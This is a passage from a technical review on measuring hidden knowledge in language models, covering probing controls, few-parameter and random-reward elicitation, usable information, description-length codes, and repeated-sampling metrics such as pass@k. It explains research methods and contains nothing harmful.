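A low score on random labels shows that a probe is bad at memorising. The probe may still have learned something about the world from its training set, which this test can't detect because random labels contain no patterns to learn. Suppose London is the right answer in most of the training pairs where it appears. A probe with high selectivity could still learn to favour London and get many new pairs right, even if the model holds no information about the people in question.

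Zhong and colleagues addressed this gap by randomising the inputs and keeping the real answers. When they randomised only BERT's token vectors, OptiPrompt could still learn the link between "football" and FIFA, and it got 45.8% of the membership facts right. The most common answer accounts for only 2.2% of them. The equivalent test for a correctness probe is to train the same classifier on hidden states from a random network and measure how much of its score remains.

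Researchers also need to follow Gekhman and colleagues' rule that a probe must not train on the facts it will test. If the training set contains "Dante, Florence, correct", the probe may have stored the answer to a test pair that reads "Dante, the city of Florence". Putting only "Dante, Ravenna" in the test set doesn't help, because the probe may have learned to reject any other city for Dante. All the pairs about a fact should therefore go in the same set, either training or test. This separation is not enough on its own. OptiPrompt's training and test facts never overlapped, but it still found a fifth of the answers in a random network, which contained no facts.

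### Does a tiny update prove the ability was there?

The same question now comes up about abilities, such as solving arithmetic problems, that a model shows only after further training. One argument is that if changing a handful of numbers produces a large improvement, the change seems too small to contain the ability, so the model must have had it already.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one closes when training can change only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across tasks, model sizes and model families, an S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered.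 The paper presents this as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

The argument from size is strong for a list of unrelated facts. An update of a hundred 16-bit parameters holds 1,600 bits. Picking one of LAMA's 21,000 possible answers takes about 14.4 bits, so the update could specify at most about 111 answers. If a model began to pass on thousands of unrelated facts it had failed before, nearly all of them must have come from somewhere other than the update.

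The argument is much weaker where the answers follow a pattern. "Always answer Antarctica" also takes about 14.4 bits, and it gets most of the continent questions right. The five-vector version of OptiPrompt trains 3,840 numbers per relation, within the range that recovered 95% of the gap in the fine-tuning study. A few thousand numbers can hold useful shortcuts. The share of the gap recovered is also hard to interpret without knowing what the gap consists of. If the pretrained model fails mostly because it writes its answers in the wrong format, training a few parameters may fix that and recover a large share.

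Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer numbers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model writes several solutions, a checker rewards the correct ones, and an update makes those more likely. Training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Each number shifts many weights at once, through fixed random combinations of directions already prominent in the weights.

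The result depends heavily on the training method. With the same 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and fine-tuning 84%. The starting model was the same in each case, so the number of parameters needed must depend on more than the model's ability. The number needed also varies by model family. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five.

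Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stores the required knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also mention evidence that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining, which would make it less surprising that so few parameters are enough. The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. For a second set of runs, trained on harder problems, they took the untrained model's GSM8K score, 88.2%, from an earlier study. Training thirteen parameters raised it to 91.8%, a gain of under 4 points instead of 15, so much of the 15-point gain may reflect how the researchers prompted and graded the untrained model.

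Researchers can also count the bits of information that training adds, instead of the parameters it changes. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define such a measure, which is related to description length, and use it to distinguish learning a format from gaining an ability. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a model to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from one example.

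### Rewards decided by a coin

Instead of limiting how much training can store, researchers can stop it from revealing which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, did this by replacing the checker in reinforcement learning with a coin. The model writes four responses to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0 at random. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the update makes the first and third responses more likely and the other two less likely, whichever of them is correct. Mao and colleagues prove that the reward carries no information about correctness:

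$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

Once the problem *X* and the training history *H* are known, the reward *R* gives no further information about whether the response is correct (*C*). The raw update for a problem averages to zero over all possible coin flips. A single run can still drift, in directions that depend on what the model already tends to write.

The main experiments used saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Each copy received 500 updates on computer-generated arithmetic problems and was then tested on 200 new ones. An early copy, saved after 34 billion tokens, gained about half a point on average with either correct or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, but random ones added only 4.3. Training then continued on a more selective mix of texts,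 a stage called mid-training. After 5 billion tokens of this stage, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

The individual runs varied widely around that average. Four of the eight finished between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. Random-reward training is therefore an unreliable test for an ability, and a failure to improve is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

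To better test where the gains come from, Mao and colleagues took two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, and trained both on the same responses with the same coin flips.

| Source of the responses | Copy trained | Starting score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best of 16 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
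| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later copy gained more from both sets of responses, so the difference must come from the model being trained. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. A copy that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run. When they removed the instruction as well, no score rose above 23%. The training that kept the instruction is unlikely to have taught arithmetic, since it contained neither problems nor correct answers.

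Results from the best runs need some caution, because a researcher has to know the right answers to pick those runs out. Choosing one of eight runs can add up to three bits of information about correctness (the base-2 logarithm of eight), and Mao and colleagues point out that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect run and a poor one. The averages don't have this problem, but they still don't show that the model could already do everything it did after training. Random rewards may only have led it to a more reliable way of writing out answers. The mid-training texts also included problems in the style of GSM8K, so the later copies had practised similar work.

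For hidden factual knowledge, the choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to work out its answer, but a question about Dante's birthplace does not. Mao and colleagues also tested programming and questions about invented people, but the prompts about invented people listed all the relevant facts. A closed-book version would be a better test of hidden knowledge, because neither the question nor the reward would contain the answer. Its test set would need balanced answers, since a run could drift by chance towards a single answer, such as "Antarctica".

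## Usable information and description length: knowledge as ease of extraction

A probe that scores well may have read the answer from the hidden state or learned it from the training labels. Researchers test for the second possibility after training the probe, using controls with random labels or random weights. Another approach includes the difficulty of extraction in the definition of knowledge, so that a model holds a fact to the extent that a limited observer can easily extract it. This approach uses tools from information theory, but the field's standard measure, mutual information, gives a strange result for hidden states.

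### Why Shannon's measure cannot tell models apart

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of question-answer pairs are correct, an observer who has seen nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty about each label. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that another variable *X* removes:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Processing *X* can destroy this information but never add to it, a result called the data-processing inequality. A model computes its hidden states from the text with fixed weights, so a hidden state cannot carry more information about a label than the text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that BERT's states carry exactly as much as the sentence. The proof assumes only that no two sentences produce the same states, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its states.

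By this measure, even an untrained network holds every fact that anyone can put into a question. The text "Where was Dante born? Florence" determines whether the answer is correct, so it carries the full bit of information about correctness. The hidden state of any network carries the same bit if different texts produce different hidden states, which can be true even when the weights are random.

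### Limiting the observer

Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted messages to show why this is a problem. An encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted version, because unlimited computation could break the encryption. In practice, an analyst without the key learns almost nothing from the encrypted message.

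They therefore fix a set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers, and call it a predictive family, $\mathcal{V}$. Each predictor *f* takes an input *x* and gives every possible label a probability. The remaining uncertainty is the average cost, in bits, of the best predictor in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

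A label costs nothing if the predictor gave it a probability of 1. It costs 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 3.3 bits at 0.1. Without any input, the same calculation gives $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The family of predictors must let the observer ignore the input. With a linear classifier, the observer can do this by setting the weights to zero. This condition keeps usable information from falling below zero. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

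A small example shows how processing can increase it. Take two people and two cities, and code each as 0 or 1:

| Pair | Person | City | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante, Florence | 0 | 0 | correct |
| Dante, Pisa | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| Galileo, Florence | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| Galileo, Pisa | 1 | 1 | correct |

Half of each person's pairs are correct, and so are half of each city's. A linear classifier adds up the weighted person and city codes, and no weighted sum can express that the two must match. Its best prediction is therefore a probability of 0.5 for every label, which gives 0 bits of usable information. If a processing step first outputs 1 when the codes match and 0 when they don't, a linear classifier on that output can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information is 1 bit both before and after the step.

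A less reliable step would give a value in between. Suppose that, on a larger set of pairs, the output is right for 90% of the correct pairs and 90% of the wrong ones. The best predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label the output indicates. Its average log loss is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of usable information.

Processing can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may contain a lot of total information about a label but little usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

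Researchers have to estimate usable information from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of this estimate. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. It is looser for a more flexible family of predictors, because the family's best predictor on the sample can fit chance patterns in it.

### The gap depends on the observer

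Hidden knowledge can now be written in bits. If *h* is the hidden state and *o* is the output, such as the probability of the proposed answer, then for one family

$$\text{gap}_{\mathcal{V}} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(o \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid o) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

The uncertainty without any input cancels out. This version removes one of the imbalances in the earlier comparisons, because a predictor is now trained on the output too. Villuri and colleagues use similar terms to define what a model knows and what it expresses, with a linear observer for the hidden states.

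The choice of family can change the gap's size and even its sign. Suppose a dataset contains many people, half born in Florence and half in Pisa, and pairs each person with both cities. An early hidden state contains two numbers, one for the birthplace the model has recalled and one for the city in the proposed answer. Later layers compare the two numbers imperfectly, and the model's yes-or-no output is right 90% of the time.

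| Predictor family | From the hidden state (bits) | From the output (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Small neural networks | 1 | 0.53 | +0.47 |

Both rows use the same model, facts and labels, but the measured amount of hidden knowledge changes with the probe. The model seems to express more than this layer holds when the probe is linear, but nearly half a bit per answer is hidden when the probe is a small neural network.

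The gap also depends on what counts as the output. The vocabulary normally has far more tokens than the final hidden state has numbers, so converting the state into logits usually loses nothing, and any weighted sum of the state's numbers is also a weighted sum of the logits. A linear observer can then extract exactly as much from the full list of logits as from the final state at the same position, so the gap is zero. For this observer, a gap can appear at this last step only if the researcher reduces the output to fewer numbers, such as the probability of one answer.

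### A budget for computation

Computing time can also limit an observer. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. A model's explicit knowledge is what people can reliably get by sampling its answers to well-chosen prompts. Its implicit knowledge is whatever an algorithm can work out, with a fixed amount of computation, from the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text. Sampling is one such algorithm, so implicit knowledge includes explicit knowledge.

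The simplest example of the difference is the probability a model assigns to a given sentence. An algorithm with access to the model's token probabilities only has to multiply them, but the model generally cannot state the result when asked. Estimating it from samples is impractical for all but short texts. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, appears about once in 29 billion samples.

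Another of their examples is closer to factual knowledge. The algorithm calculates a statement's log-probability after a prefix that calls it true and again after one that calls it false, and subtracts:

$$\Delta(s) = \log P(s \mid \text{“true” prefix}) - \log P(s \mid \text{“false” prefix})$$

It classifies the statement as true if the difference is positive, and can average over several wordings to reduce the effect of any single prompt.

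Implicit knowledge in this sense is measured only from output probabilities, so *Inside-Out* would still class it as external. A gap between explicit and implicit knowledge therefore comes from measuring the same outputs in two different ways.

The budget limits how long the algorithm runs but not what it contains. A program that contained an encyclopaedia could answer questions quickly while hardly using the model. V-information has a similar problem, because a large enough family of predictors includes some with the facts already built in. The definition uses the best predictor in the family, however many labelled examples it would take to find it.

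### Paying for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, close this loophole by counting the information needed to convey the probe. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the true label probability *p*, Alice can use it to send that label in −log₂ *p* bits. A good probe shortens the encoded labels, but Bob doesn't have it, so the message must also convey the probe in some way.

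Their online code does this without ever sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both then train a probe on that block and end up with identical copies. Alice uses the probe to encode the second block, both train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all *n* labels. If *t_i* is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, and *θ_i* is the probe trained on them, the total over *S* blocks is

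$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

The following invented example has 1,600 answers labelled correct or wrong, and hidden states from two different layers, A and B.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: bits in block | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: bits in block |
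|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.7 | 280 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.4 | 320 |
| Total | | | 520 | | 980 |

The two probes could well reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,600 labels, but the code for layer B is almost twice as long because its probe needed many more examples before it could predict the labels well.

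The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be very expensive, so this method replaces each weight with a range of values, described by a probability distribution. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs little precision and costs few bits. The total is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\right]$$

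Here *w* is the probe's weights, *α* is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, and *β* is the distribution that training produces. The first term measures how far *β* is from *α*, which gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels. Training minimises the sum, and in Voita and Titov's version it also removes neurons that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

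### Real labels and random ones

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with the control task from Hewitt and Liang, in which each word gets a random part-of-speech tag. The training text had about 950,000 words, and the probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. ELMo's layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while layers 1 and 2 use the context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real (kbits) | Online code, random (kbits) | Variational code, real (kbits) | Variational code, random (kbits) |
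|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the online code for the random tags is 75% longer. The probe is more accurate on random tags because they depend only on the word, which is exactly what layer 0 represents, while real tags can also depend on the sentence. The code for the random tags is longer because the probe had to memorise them word by word. The variational method, which prunes the probe, also kept more units for the random tags, with 214 and 137 in the two hidden layers, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

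Codelength also depended less on the details of the experiment than accuracy did. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 was more accurate on the real tags (97.48% against 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% against 97.48% with another), but the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

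A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy that kept layer 0 and had random weights above it. On part-of-speech tags, layer 1 scored 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one, with online codes of 192 and 294 kbits, so codelength separates the two more clearly than accuracy does. But the code for layer 0 alone was 462 kbits, so the random layers shortened it by more than a third just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. A short code therefore does not prove that the model learned something in training, and researchers still need the random network as a baseline. The online and variational codes can also rank the two models differently. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the trained model had a shorter online code than layer 2 of the random one (55 kbits against 65) but a longer variational code (56.8 against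 54.3).

These experiments concern grammar. To use the online code for facts, researchers would need to put all the pairs about a fact in the same block, for the same reason they keep those pairs together when splitting data into training and test sets.

### Should a probe be as strong as possible?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the idea that researchers should prefer simple probes. Its argument starts from a bound that holds for any probe *q*:

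$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h)$$

The last term is the probe's average loss in bits. A probe with lower loss brings the right-hand side closer to the true mutual information, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, a probe that learns a task is no different from one that finds the task's structure in the hidden states.

The paper then measures how much information BERT's states add to a baseline that sees each word without its context. For part-of-speech tags, the estimate for BERT was higher than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the representations in this way is a control equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, which changes the labels, as long as the change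 is random.

The argument is correct if the goal is to measure mutual information, but that goal makes little sense for factual knowledge. The strongest possible probe for correct answers would reconstruct the question from the hidden state and look up the answer in an encyclopaedia. It would extract the full bit from any network whose hidden states differ from question to question, and its score would not show which facts the network had learned. The paper acknowledges that its result casts doubt on the purpose of probing, and it calls for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

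Two of its authors later proposed one. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much a hidden state helps an observer who starts with no knowledge of the task and has seen only a set of *N* labelled examples, *d_N*:

$$I_\theta(h \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid h, d_N)$$

With no examples, the value is zero. With very few, it can be negative. This happened with BERT, where the probe overfitted and predicted worse than an observer who ignored BERT's states. With unlimited examples, under certain technical conditions, the value approaches the V-information for the observer's family of predictors, or Shannon's mutual information if that family includes the true distribution. The dispute over simple and complex probes is therefore partly about how much data the observer gets. Online codelength is closely related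 because it adds up the observer's prediction losses as the number of examples grows.

### Counting the bits that fine-tuning adds

Researchers can apply the same accounting to a whole language model as it is fine-tuned. Donoway and colleagues record the cost of each training label just before the model learns from it, add up these costs, and subtract what the finished model would pay for the same number of new examples:

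$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The result, excess description length, estimates how much information the model learned that also helps on new cases. If encoding 100 training labels takes 60 bits in total, and encoding test labels with the trained model takes 0.2 bits each, the excess is 60 − (100 × 0.2) = 40 bits. With random labels, the expected excess is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help predict new ones.

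Even one example can make a large difference when the model already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?". A single example may show which kind the task requires. The excess per example should then be highest at the start and fall as the dataset grows.

Teaching should produce a different curve. In one of their simplified models, a task consists of *K* separate concepts, and the model learns a concept by seeing one example of it, which lowers the cost of later examples of that concept by *Δ* bits. The expected excess per example is then

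$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \Delta \cdot \frac{K}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

For 100 concepts, this gives about 0.05*Δ* after 10 examples, a peak of 0.30*Δ* after 179, and 0.10*Δ* after 1,000. The early rise indicates teaching, because each example contributes more once the model has covered more of the task.

Donoway and colleagues report that experiments with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks fit these predictions. In the most useful test, they first taught a model multiplication, then trained it on a task that required multiplication. The curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* extends the experiments to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

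The measure has some weaknesses as a test for hidden abilities. It depends on the training procedure, and a learning rate that is too low can raise the excess even if the final model is equally good, because the loss stays high for longer. Learning the answer format can also distort the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

Facts add a further difficulty because many are unrelated, so training on some may not help with the rest. The excess stays near zero if the model lacks the test facts, because its test loss hardly changes, and also if the model already states those facts correctly before training. Researchers therefore have to consider the excess together with the gain in accuracy. A large gain from a few bits suggests elicitation, but a shortcut, such as always answering "Antarctica", can produce the same result. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge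 that their measure doesn't distinguish understanding from the use of statistical patterns.

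## Repeated sampling: a fact is known if enough attempts include it

Measuring usable information or description length requires labelled examples and a trained predictor. Asking a model the same question many times and counting the right answers is much simpler. Repeated sampling can find facts that greedy decoding misses, such as an author's name that starts with the second most likely token. But researchers have to choose how many attempts to allow and how many must be right, and these choices can determine whether a fact counts as known.

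### From HighlyKnown to Unknown

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) needed to find out which facts a model already knew before they fine-tuned it on new ones. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from Wikidata triples. They put each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions about the same relation. For every prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, giving 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per fact.

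| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24 |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23 |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17 |
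| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36 |

For this model, 24% of the facts count as known if greedy decoding has to produce the correct answer with every prompt, 47% if it has to do so with at least one prompt, and 64% if a single correct sample is enough.

To check the categories, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some facts and tested it on others. When the training set had a natural mix of categories and training was stopped at its best point, the model correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown. The order of the categories is therefore sensible, but one right answer among 160 samples is weak evidence that the model will give that answer reliably after fine-tuning.

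The researchers also tried P(True), the probability a model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. When they used low P(True) to label a similar share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model got far more of those facts right. Using fewer than ten prompts had a similar effect, so the label "Unknown" depends partly on how many prompts the researchers used.

### The most frequent answer

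To test what models do with corrected facts in multi-step problems, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, first had to find the facts each model lacked. They sampled ten responses per fact and counted it as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one. They also measured knowledge confidence, the share of responses that were correct.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a model names Florence as Dante's birthplace three times out of ten and spreads its other answers over four cities, none of which it names more than twice. The fact counts as known under the plurality rule, with a confidence of 0.3. If the model instead names Florence four times and Pisa six times, the fact counts as unknown, although the confidence rises to 0.4. This happens because the plurality rule also depends on how often the model repeats the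 same wrong answer.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. In tests of eight models, confidence clustered near 1 for known facts and was mostly close to 0 for unknown ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that models either know a fact with high confidence or are clearly aware that they don't. The confidence scores don't establish this awareness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also has a confidence of 0.

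Taking more samples doesn't help a fact pass the plurality rule if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. But the chance of seeing the right answer at least once keeps growing, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that it approaches 1 for any answer whose probability is above zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same difference in practice: the share of problems with at least one correct solution eventually passed 95%, but majority voting and other ways of choosing a solution stopped improving before 100 samples.

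### At least one success in *k* attempts

The most lenient common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. It became popular in tests of programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A developer can run all 100 programs against a set of tests and keep one that works. A user who asks for someone's birthplace has no equivalent test, and can pick the right answer out of 100 only by already knowing it. For facts, pass@k therefore measures whether a model can produce the correct answer, and a model may produce many correct answers that a user couldn't identify.

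To estimate pass@k for one question, researchers draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 100 samples are correct and *k* is 10. The ten picks miss one of the correct samples with a probability of 90/100. If they do, they miss the other with a probability of 89/99. The estimate is therefore

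$$1 - \frac{90}{100} \times \frac{89}{99} \approx 0.19$$

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@10 directly from the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. For a rate of 0.02, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The bias is most obvious when *n* is small. If a researcher draws only ten samples and one is correct, the shortcut gives 0.65, whereas the formula gives 1 because those ten attempts included a right answer.

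A model's score on a dataset is the average over its questions, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at higher *k*. Suppose one model has a 0.1 probability of giving the right answer on every question, while another is always right on a tenth of the questions and never right on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at 100 attempts the first scores nearly 100% and the second still scores 10%. Real datasets mix easy and hard questions, and *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that the share of questions still missed after $n$ samples can shrink slowly, in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. If α is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples.

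An answer can be missing from every sample and still have a nonzero probability. If a model gives an answer with probability *p*, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples has, with 95% confidence, a probability below about 0.3%. For 100 samples, the limit is about 3%. *Inside-Out* describes correct answers that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts, but these could be rare rather than impossible.

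Ordinary sampling never rules a token out, so every fact would count as known after enough attempts. Many researchers prevent very unlikely outputs with a setting called top-p, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The choice of *p* can matter more than the number of samples. Suppose the first tokens of four possible answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.34, 0.12 and 0.04, and the third answer is correct. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only the first two tokens, so the correct answer can never appear. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the first three, and the third has a probability of 0.125 after rescaling, so the correct answer is almost certain to appear within 100 attempts.

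### Thinking before answering

Each attempt so far has been a direct answer, but developers now train many models to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This clearly helps with arithmetic, but a question like "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning also helps with such questions, using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how well the model retrieves its facts or works out an answer from them.

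The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection from a difficult factual benchmark, and 903 of its questions need only one fact. The other set has 250 questions from EntityQuestions on each of four relations: a book's author, a person's spouse, a musician's record label and a product's manufacturer. These relations have many possible answers, which makes guessing hard. The researchers drew 100 answers per question in each mode, and Gemini-2.5-Flash graded them against the key.

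Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled. To sum up each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues defined

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{1 \cdot g_1 + 2 \cdot g_2 + \dots + N \cdot g_N}{1 + 2 + \dots + N}$$

Here *g_k* is the percentage by which reasoning raises pass@k, and Ω is the average of these improvements, with more weight on larger values of *k*. If reasoning improved pass@1 by 10% and pass@2 by 40%, Ω(2) would be (1 × 10 + 2 × 40) / 3, or 30%. The study uses *N* = 100, so about three-quarters of the weight falls on values of *k* above 50.

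Ω was higher for the less capable models, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. But Ω is relative, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, and a model with a low starting score can get a high Ω from a small gain. The researchers also used the developer's recommended settings for Qwen3-32B, a top-p of 0.95 with reasoning on and 0.8 with it off, so some of its correct answers may have been possible to sample in only one mode. The difference in settings can't explain the whole effect, because Gemini-2.5-Flash also improved with identical settings in both modes.

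### Filler text and lists of facts

A reasoning trace could help even if its content is useless. Each token a model writes takes another pass through its layers, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash by replacing each trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

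Ordinary reasoning reached 0.279 and 0.569 on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so filler seems to provide most of the gain on a first attempt. Some of this gain may come from the switch to reasoning mode, for which the model may have had more training. A control with a single "Let me think." did worse than the full-length filler, which suggests that the extra computation also matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with filler length up to 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards. Across all values of *k*, no length of filler matched real reasoning.

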